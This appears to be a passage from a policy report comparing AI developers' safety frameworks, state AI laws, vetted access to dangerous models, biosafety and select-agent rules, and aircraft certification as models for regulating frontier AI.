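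OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with new laws, says only that it "may solicit" outside opinions. OpenAI has gone further in practice. In November 2026 it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would assess its models and safeguards from a secure site inside the company. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, but it is a pilot that OpenAI could end.

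The two companies also treat internal use differently. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the High threshold for hacking needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before staff use it on a large scale. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from 2025, welcomed the attention to this risk but objected that OpenAI had not said how sure it must be that its safeguards work. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for each stage: sealed-off environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and defences against misuse after release. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. Staff could therefore use the model for weeks before the public learns of the danger.

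Open-weight models fit poorly into any of these schemes, because users can remove the safeguards. A developer that publishes weights has to test beforehand what the model could do without those safeguards. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b. It trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and released the original after concluding that even the altered copy fell short of the High threshold.

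### What happens when a rival is less careful

A company that keeps strict rules may lose customers to one that does not. To address this, OpenAI's framework has a clause under which it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as AI News reported in *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. To use the clause, OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

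Anthropic changed the basis of its policy in February 2026. In its earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI, Anthropic had promised in the first version to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of its industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

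Anthropic argues that the public faces the combined risk from every developer. If the most careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving highly capable models. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. It admits it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. It also says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other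 circumstances, which leaves the choice entirely to the company.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the fair point that the earlier versions were never as binding as they looked. Anthropic could always revise them, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But outsiders could point to a clear promise in the old wording. The new policy adds a requirement that both the board and the trust approve any decision to go ahead that Anthropic justifies by marginal risk, meaning the risk its models add to what others already make possible.

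Anthropic's argument also weakens the case for relying on frameworks alone. If one careful company cannot keep the public safe, each company's promises about its own models will not be enough. Anthropic accepts this, and writes that outside bodies should probably decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

### What the revisions strengthened and dropped

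Most revisions have replaced fixed rules with judgement. Anthropic's first policy called for tests every three months and a sixfold safety margin between a model and the next threshold. In October 2024 the company lengthened the interval to six months because frequent deadlines had left too little room for better testing. It also dropped the fixed margin because nobody knew how to calculate one reliably. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had fallen short of the old rules in a few ways. One round of tests finished three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk.

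On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which protects models that might help a novice make a biological weapon, so that it no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it activated the standard for the first time with the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic explained that the main danger was large numbers of people getting past the model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal the weights made little difference to it. This is a reasonable argument about novices, but an outsider could not tell whether Anthropic had changed its view of the threat or found the original standard too hard to meet.

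The 2026 rewrite also added duties. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The company must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. It must also set public safety goals, grade its own progress and pay for a yearly outside check on whether it followed its procedures. In April it gave the trust the power to approve outside reviewers. In July it stopped requiring that all regular staff receive the complete Risk Report and set a minimum of 200 employees instead, because some of the information had become too sensitive to share widely.

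In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it revised its framework in April 2025 because safety would increasingly depend on having the right safeguards in practice. Until then, its models had been too weak to pose severe risks even without safeguards. The company began treating AI self-improvement as a separate danger and gave more attention to misbehaviour during internal use. It stopped tracking persuasion, which it did not think met its criteria for severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. The old Critical threshold had described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, which seems severe.

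After the Astra and Hugging Face episodes, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework again, so that it would cover training as well as release.

### How the frameworks score against older industries

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the 12 frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The researchers, who work at SaferAI, wrote 65 weighted criteria and scored each framework on them. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. For each of the 780 scores, the researchers gave reasons, quotations from the framework and suggestions for improvement.

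Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, because they used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody has listed yet. Only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in any detail, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. The researchers also found commitments that had weakened over time without a clear explanation.

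Anthropic's score of 34% reflects whether commitments appeared in a document, not how good they were or whether the company kept them. A company would therefore score well with a thorough document and badly with a thin one, however careful it was in practice. The study did not score any airlines, so the figure does not show that Anthropic is a third as careful as one. Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors, had also led the work that supplied the benchmark. The researchers acknowledge that the scoring involved judgement, and they did it before Anthropic's rewrite.

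Comparing the companies with each other is more useful. A framework that combined the best practices found among the 12 would score 54%, three times the median. On governance alone, it would score 75%, against a median of 20%. Whether or not AI companies should behave like airlines, each has left out measures that a competitor has already adopted. Improving governance doesn't depend mainly on new science, since other industries worked out how to use risk officers and auditors long ago.

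### From voluntary documents to legal duties

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, so a company can break the law by ignoring its own framework. The framework must cover, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and manages the risks of internal use. Developers must also report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is not yet clear what would count as a violation. The company still chooses its own thresholds and decides which safeguards are sufficient.

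A company can also choose which document the law applies to. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for California and the European Union, and kept the *Preparedness Framework* for practices that "go beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026). The legal document is broader in one respect, because it covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, while the *Preparedness Framework* covers risks of thousands of deaths or injuries. But only the *Preparedness Framework* includes the instruction to halt development at the Critical threshold. The nearest equivalent in the legal document is a statement that OpenAI may approve further development when the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic also handles its legal duties in separate documents, so its *Responsible Scaling Policy* remains voluntary.

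New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company the law covers. New York gives developers much less time than California to report an incident, but it also lets them write their own frameworks.

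Illinois has addressed the lack of outside checks. Its SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. An auditor can discover that a company skipped a test or ignored a threshold, which outsiders can rarely establish today. But a company that has promised little will pass more easily.

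The European Union asks for more detail. Its AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a developer can show that it meets them by signing a code of practice and giving regulators a framework that follows it. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025. The code requires every signatory to assess certain risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI's legal framework therefore covers manipulation, which is closely related to the persuasion risk that the company had stopped tracking a year earlier. However, OpenAI calls this work "exploratory" and has not set danger levels for manipulation.

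The code requires signatories to define measurable tiers for every risk they identify, including manipulation. At least one tier must be beyond the model's current capabilities, so that companies describe the next danger before a model poses it. The highest of OpenAI's three tiers for hacking, as published in May 2026, is worded almost the same as the Critical threshold that Astra reached in September. OpenAI would therefore have to add a fourth tier to satisfy the code, and it would decide how dangerous a model must be to reach that tier.

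## The case for vetted access, as with dangerous pathogens

A company that finds a model too dangerous for the general public can still offer it to people it has checked. Governments have long handled dangerous pathogens similarly. Researchers need live anthrax bacteria to develop vaccines and tests, so the US government lets some laboratories keep them. It inspects those laboratories and has the FBI check everyone who will have access. Supporters of vetted access to the most dangerous AI models hope it would get the models to defenders early and keep them from most attackers.

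### From Asilomar to the biosafety levels

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different species. Some feared that an altered bacterium could escape and make people ill. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume.

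The scientists agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Ordinary good practice was enough for the safest work. Riskier experiments required sealed facilities, or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and scientists would put off the most dangerous ones. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned this agreement into the NIH Guidelines. Any institution that takes NIH money for such research has to follow them and set up a biosafety committee, with at least two outside members, to review experiments. The NIH relaxed the rules over the next few years, as experience suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated.

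The four biosafety levels also match precautions to danger. At level 1, students can work at an open bench with microbes that do not make healthy adults ill. Level 2, for microbes such as salmonella, restricts who may enter and requires enclosed cabinets for work that might create a spray. Level 3 is for microbes that can kill people who breathe them in, such as tuberculosis bacteria, and the building has to draw air into the laboratory so that none drifts out. Researchers study Ebola at level 4, where they wear sealed suits with their own air supply or handle the virus inside sealed cabinets. The right level depends on the work as well as the microbe, since growing a large quantity is riskier than testing a small sample.

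All of these measures guard against accidents. The organisers at Asilomar kept biological weapons off the agenda. A level 4 laboratory's safeguards protect its neighbours from a leak, but they are not a check on whether anyone inside wants to cause one.

### Who may hold a dangerous pathogen

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with links to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by post using the letterhead of a fake laboratory. Prosecutors had to charge him with fraud, because owning plague bacteria was not a crime. Congress responded in 1996 with controls on transfers of dangerous pathogens. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress extended the controls to possession and use.

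The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers more than 60 pathogens and toxins. A laboratory that wants to keep one must register, explain what it will do and where, and name an official who answers for compliance. Inspectors visit before the government grants a registration and again while it is in force. The FBI checks each person who will have access, and the law bars fugitives, people with serious criminal convictions and several other groups. For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory must also judge whether its staff are suitable and keep that judgment up to date. A laboratory can send a sample only to another registered laboratory, and only after the government has approved the transfer. It must report any loss or theft immediately.

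These rules control objects and the people who handle them, but they do little to control knowledge, which was the problem in the dispute over H5N1 bird flu.

### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 Fouchier's team submitted its study of flu transmission between ferrets to *Science*, and Kawaoka's team submitted a similar one to *Nature*. The NIH had funded both. The US government asked for advice from its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts. In December the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let somebody repeat the work. Officials promised to find a way to give the full text to researchers who needed it, such as those watching for dangerous changes in wild flu viruses.

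No system existed for sharing the papers only with vetted readers. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, agreed to stop this kind of work for 60 days, and the pause eventually lasted a year. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that no one could set up selective sharing quickly enough, because no one had settled who would hold the papers or who would qualify to read them. They favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his manuscript abroad.

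The board reconsidered in March. The revised papers made clear that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air, and the board heard that the details could help with surveillance. It voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

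The board had wanted vetted access, but the only practical choices were to tell everyone or no one. AI companies can offer vetted access as long as they keep a model on servers they control. The dispute also shows the problem with starting a review late, because by the time the board saw the papers, both teams had made the viruses, presented some of their findings and written up the methods.

### US policy since May 2025

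The US government issued its first policy on dual-use research in March 2012, just before the board's second vote. It applied to 15 pathogens and toxins. Officials added policies in 2014 and 2017, and a broader replacement was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the new policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

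The U.S. government released the new policy on 28 July 2026, almost 11 months after that deadline (NIH, *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces all the earlier ones. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful in any of seven ways (for example, by helping it spread or resist treatment) and could have serious consequences for society. It replaces the list of agents with an assessment of each project's risk.

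Research that might cross into the banned category can be funded only after an independent panel has reviewed it. Scientists must declare in writing whether their proposals fall into either category, and the panel can audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations. If work turns out to be dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop immediately and tell the funder within 24 hours. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Agencies have until January 2027 to issue detailed guidance. The executive order's suspension of potentially dangerous federally funded work remains in force until the new system is running.

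The policy has two large gaps. It only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures. It also does not cover purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, unless a country or organisation on a US list of concerns is involved. A project comes under the policy once somebody plans to make the designed agent in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group to monitor the use of AI rather than restrict it.

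That makes the step from computer to laboratory more important. Researchers often order synthetic DNA from companies that make it to specification. A company that screens orders compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks who the customer is, and investigates anything suspicious before shipping. Many suppliers have done this voluntarily for years. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory, because AI may erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach.

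On 5 November the White House issued a stronger policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, describes it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Scientists with federal life sciences funding must buy DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with software that a government institute has verified. They must also check their customers and keep records for at least eight years. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory may run only jobs that verified software has authorised.

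The policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers, so a supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to pay for screening. A bill introduced in January by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would cover every supplier selling to US customers, with audits and tests by people posing as attackers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. Hopkins (2026) expects such rules to spread abroad because foreign suppliers want access to the American market (*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*).

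### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic therefore chose to let defenders use the model before attackers had anything like it, as set out in *Project Glasswing* (2026).

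Anthropic chose 11 launch partners for Project Glasswing, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also chose more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It did not publish detailed criteria for choosing them. When it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries in June, it required each to meet its security standards before joining. It estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

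Partners used the model to look for flaws in their own software and in open-source code, and to stage mock attacks on their systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, and checking, reporting and repairing them had become the hard part.

In June Anthropic released the filtered Fable 5 to the public. In August it widened access to Mythos 5 in a different way, described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Customers could buy security tools that ran Mythos 5 in the background and gave them only a finished product, such as a suggested repair. They had no direct access to the model, so they could not ask it for an attack.

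Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers, which Anthropic describes in its *Cyber Verification Program*:

- Defense Access is for work such as analysing malicious software and confirming flaws. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
- Red Team Access is for organisations that stage authorised attacks. They must show evidence of their work and attest that they run background checks, and up to 75 people can use it.
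- Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and flight operations. Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government and allows up to 25 users.

Members of Glasswing move into the top tier without a new review for the models they already use. People review the warnings that Anthropic's automated monitors raise. But organisations exempt from the usual data storage can keep that exemption for their internal work, so Anthropic has less to examine if one of their employees misuses a model.

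### GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI offered wider access to hacking skills. It announced GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after Mythos Preview, in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), and said it was expanding its vetting programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Most of them got existing models that refused fewer security questions. GPT-5.4-Cyber went to those who gave further proof that they were defenders, starting with a limited group of security companies, organisations and researchers. It could, for example, check a finished program for flaws or malicious behaviour without the source code.

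OpenAI relied on identity checks and what it calls trust signals about the user. It warned that it might restrict the model where it could not see how people were using it, such as when a customer stores no data or reaches the model through another company's platform. Government applicants went through the same checks as commercial ones, a source told Axios (*OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*, 2026). In May, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, again as a limited preview (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). Vetted access has therefore become OpenAI's standing arrangement for its most permissive hacking models.

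OpenAI applied the idea to biology when it launched GPT-Rosalind on 16 April. The model helps scientists analyse genetic data, design proteins and plan experiments. In one test on unpublished RNA sequences, the best of its ten attempts to predict what a sequence would do beat 95% of past scores by human experts. OpenAI at first limited the model to approved business customers in the United States, according to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Early users included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna.

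An applicant had to show that its research was legitimate and had a clear public benefit. OpenAI's *Request access* form also asked for controls against misuse by insiders and a named person responsible for safety, and the person applying had to pass a government ID check. The customer was responsible for much of the daily supervision. It had to limit access to staff with an approved need and remove that access promptly when the need ended.

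In September OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide. Its current guide, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, describes two tiers. Discovery is for everyday scientific work and uses an older model under stricter monitoring. Research includes the stronger GPT-6 version and requires a further review. Customers in both tiers may use the models only for internal work, not to build public products. OpenAI therefore monitors its more trusted users less closely, although they have the more capable model. Under biosafety levels, by contrast, everyone who works with the most dangerous microbes must take the strictest precautions, regardless of their standing.

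### What carried over from biology

The table compares the Select Agent rules with the access programmes of Anthropic and OpenAI.

| | Select Agent Program | Vetted access to AI models |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules cover | A government list of pathogens and toxins | Models or abilities that the developer considers dangerous |
| Who admits users | Government agencies | The developer, together with the US government for Anthropic's top tier |
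| Checks on people | The FBI checks everyone with access | The developer checks the applicant; employers vouch for staff in Anthropic's higher tiers |
| Where the hazard is | In the user's laboratory | On servers run by the developer or a cloud company |
| Supervision | Inspections and records | Stored requests, automated monitors and human review |
| Passing it on | Only to a registered laboratory, with prior approval | Internal use unless the developer approves more |
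| Penalties | Fines and prison | Loss of access |

Anthropic's first safety framework sorted models into AI Safety Levels, which it said were loosely modelled on biosafety levels. Level 1 was for systems with no serious potential for catastrophe, such as a chess program, level 2 was for the chatbots of the time, and level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. The framework kept the biosafety principle that precautions should match the danger and the rule that they should be ready before the hazard arrives.

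The comparison is weaker on how to assign a level. Doctors and microbiologists know much about Ebola from the people it has infected, but Anthropic has to estimate a new model's danger from tests, and someone may later find a better way to use the model. Anthropic also sells the models it classifies, whereas the US agencies behind the biosafety levels do not sell microbes. Those agencies had defined all four levels before most laboratories used them, while Anthropic left level 4 undefined in 2023 and planned to define it as models approached it.

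A more basic difference is that biosafety levels deal with accidents, whereas Anthropic's level 3 dealt mainly with malicious users and thieves. The Select Agent rules address those threats, and they depend on an outside authority that knows who has access. Anthropic began with biosafety levels, the less relevant half of the biological system, and in 2026 built something closer to the Select Agent rules, with itself as the authority.

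A laboratory is also easier to inspect. An inspector can test the doors, look in the freezers and compare the contents with the records. These checks can still miss a theft, because microbes multiply and a thief needs to take only a trace. Model weights are even easier to copy. An inspector checking a model's users could usually examine only their computers, and Anthropic relies on organisations to attest that those are secure.

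In one respect, though, an AI company has more control than a pathogen regulator, because its customers never hold the model's weights. They send requests to the company and receive only the outputs. The company can read every request it stores and end a customer's access in seconds, while an inspector may not return to a registered laboratory for a year or more.

The results can still be dangerous, as they were with H5N1. Such results are easier to handle in computer security than in biology, because a software flaw stops being useful to attackers once everyone has installed the repair. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it published only digital fingerprints of many of the flaws the model had found, so that it could later prove what it had known, and promised the details once repairs were available. The same delay would have achieved less for bird flu, because the world's population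 can't be protected from a virus as quickly as software can be repaired. Vetted access to a biology model would therefore have to last until there were better vaccines, surveillance and DNA screening, which could take years, whereas Glasswing was meant to give defenders a short head start.

The Select Agent Program is also small enough for the government to visit every registered organisation, since there are fewer than 300. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the strongest security tools. Nobody can inspect that many, so wider access will mean lighter checks, or more products that deliver repairs without giving users access to the model.

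### Arbitrary choices, large firms, leaks and foreigners

Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic then declined to name the 150 organisations it added in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had chosen the organisations with the most to protect or those with the best contacts.

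OpenAI shares the concern. It wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and it wants clear criteria that software can increasingly apply. Anthropic's October rules improve on its spring invitations because they list the evidence an applicant needs and let rejected applicants reapply after seven days. But the second application goes to the same company, whereas a laboratory that the Select Agent Program turns down can appeal under published regulations and then go to court. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best place for large security projects of this kind, and such a body could also hear appeals.

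Early access favours large firms almost by design. Several of Glasswing's launch partners sell security products, so a head start was valuable to them commercially as well as to the public. Anthropic can reply that a flaw in Windows or Chrome endangers far more people than one in a small company's website, and that everyone benefits when Microsoft or Google fixes it. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups in April, and in August it set aside $35 million in credits for similar work. The price per million input tokens has also fallen, from $25 for Mythos Preview to $8 for Claude Mythos 5.2.

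This reply works better for widely used software than for a hospital with an old, customised records system. Even if Anthropic approved the hospital for access to Mythos, it may have nobody who could use the model. Tools that find and suggest repairs are more useful to such a hospital than approval, provided it can afford them and has someone to install the repairs.

Vetting also fails sometimes. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, a US Army scientist who worked with the bacteria legitimately, although a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove this. Over 12 years, an army laboratory in Utah accidentally sent live anthrax to almost 200 other laboratories that expected dead samples. A vetted AI customer could likewise employ someone dishonest or have a password stolen.

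AI companies can limit the damage better than the army could, by capping the number of users, requiring secure devices and closing an account at the first sign of trouble. But each Glasswing partner may hold a list of serious unrepaired flaws, and a thief who stole it would not need the model to find them. Anthropic has found that repairs are now the bottleneck, which means these lists stay dangerous for longer.

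Foreign defenders have a stronger complaint, because all 11 of Glasswing's launch partners were American and GPT-Rosalind began with US customers only. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency later received Mythos Preview. OpenAI also later briefed the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance on its cyber model. Yet when the US government lifted its export controls on Mythos 5, Anthropic first restored access for a set of US organisations. University laboratories without an OpenAI business contract can apply for GPT-Rosalind through an academic plan, but only if they are in the United States.

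There are good reasons to treat some countries differently. In the October edition of its *Cyber Verification Program* rules, Anthropic says it considers whether someone could divert the model's abilities or a government could force a customer to hand over access. It is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve armies, spies or police. These tests could exclude an honest security team because of its country's laws, and its attackers will not face the same delay. Repairs by American software firms will protect the team's copies of Windows, but not the tax or hospital software written in its own country. Anthropic could narrow this gap by scanning such software itself, or through an approved security company, and sending back only the repairs.

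## The case for approval before release, as with aircraft

Under vetted access, the developer still decides which models are too dangerous for the public. A new type of airliner, by contrast, can't carry passengers until an outside authority accepts the evidence that its design is safe. In the United States that authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for similar rules for frontier models.

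### How an airliner gets its certificate

A manufacturer applies to the FAA for a type certificate, which approves a design rather than a single aircraft. The manufacturer and the FAA first settle which rules apply. If the design has a feature that the rules do not cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. They then agree how the manufacturer will show that the design meets each rule, whether by calculation, laboratory test or flight, and FAA pilots also fly the aircraft. For a new type, the process usually takes five to nine years. The factory and each aircraft it builds need separate approvals.

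Much of the work concerns what happens when something breaks. The more harm a failure could do, the rarer it has to be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which advises manufacturers on how to comply, sorts the effects that one or more failures have on the aircraft and on people into five classes of "failure conditions".

| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
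|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

Aircraft safety rules generally require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks that failure is. Designers therefore duplicate critical systems and keep the copies apart.

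The FAA keeps its power over an aircraft after approving it. When it finds an unsafe condition, it issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or change every aircraft of that type. It can also ground them all.

Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers report near-accidents. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction, and all 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided a crash after the same misunderstanding, but the warning had not reached TWA. In 1976 the FAA began funding a confidential reporting system and had NASA run it, so that people would not have to report their mistakes to their own regulator. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days.

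The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. It does not write the rules or certify aircraft, so it can criticise the FAA as freely as it criticises airlines.

### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators worked out the figure in the 1960s, when they were certifying Concorde. The Joint Aviation Authorities, a former group of European regulators, later set out the reasoning in *System Design and Analysis*. The group reported that airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and that faults in their systems had caused about a tenth of these. A new design should do no worse, so all its systems together should cause at most one serious accident in ten million hours.

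Nobody could check that total without analysing every system on the aircraft. The regulators therefore assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, a number the JAA called arbitrary, and gave each an equal share:

(1 in 1,000,000) × (1/10) ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour

A fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would fly 90 million hours in all. A failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 9% chance of occurring in that time. With 100 such conditions, we would expect nine accidents. The FAA has kept the limit because aircraft designed to meet it have been acceptably safe in service, but it does not treat the limit as a target for the accident rate.

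A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can test for that long. Instead, engineers combine the failure rates of separate parts. Suppose a main part fails once in a million hours, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its backup has already failed unnoticed. The chance of losing both is then one in a billion per hour. This calculation works only if the two failures are independent, so the manufacturer must also look for anything that could disable both, such as a fire or a maintenance error.

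The method does not work directly for software, because nobody can count the errors that remain after testing. The FAA instead examines how the manufacturer wrote and checked the program, and expects more rigour where a fault could do more harm. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recommends aviation's software documentation and outside checks as a model for AI. But a frontier model's weights come from training rather than from a specification, so nobody can trace them back to the requirements they serve, as an engineer can with flight software.

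### A model that answers a billion requests a day

Suppose a frontier model answers a billion requests a day. If a request counted as a flight hour, a model that met the one-in-a-billion standard could cause a catastrophe every day. To keep catastrophes to one a century, they could occur only about once in 36.5 trillion requests. If there were 100 ways for a catastrophe to happen, each would have to be a hundred times rarer than that.

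A request may be the wrong unit, however. Aviation accident rates can be given per flight, per departure or per hour, and the International Federation of Airworthiness prefers hours because they best reflect people's exposure to risk. If each request stands for a minute of use, a billion requests amount to about 17 million hours, and the same standard would allow one catastrophe every 60 days, which is one-sixtieth of the rate calculated per request for the same model.

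Both calculations also treat every request as equally likely to end in disaster. That is reasonable for accidents, and the FAA's analysis excludes sabotage, but it is not reasonable for deliberate misuse of AI. All of the risk from misuse could come from a single determined group, even among a billion harmless requests for recipes and spreadsheets.

For misuse, a better unit is the campaign, meaning one group's sustained effort to get a model's help with an attack. A regulator would need to estimate how many serious campaigns there are each year, how likely each is to get past the safeguards, how much the model's help would raise the group's chance of success, and how much harm a successful attack would do.

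In a hypothetical example, 20 groups a year seek help with a biological weapon, and the safeguards block 99% of individual attempts. A group that makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting past the safeguards at least once. If the model's help then raises the group's chance of a successful attack by one percentage point, the model adds about one attack every five years. Doubling the number of ordinary requests would not change that rate. But if the developer could permanently block each group after ten attempts, a group's chance of getting past the safeguards would fall to about 10%, and the model would add about one attack every 50 years.

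Real jailbreak attempts are not independent, because one that works once will often work again, including for other people who learn of it. Loss of control would need another unit, such as hours of unsupervised work with a given set of permissions. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so they all share any fault and could all fail at the same time.

The older rule against single failures may therefore be more useful for AI than the one-in-a-billion figure. A regulator could apply that rule without an estimate of the number of attackers. It could ask a developer to show that an attacker who gets past a model's refusals would still have to defeat a separate filter and an account check, and that no single trick defeats all three.

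### What the 737 MAX showed about delegated approval

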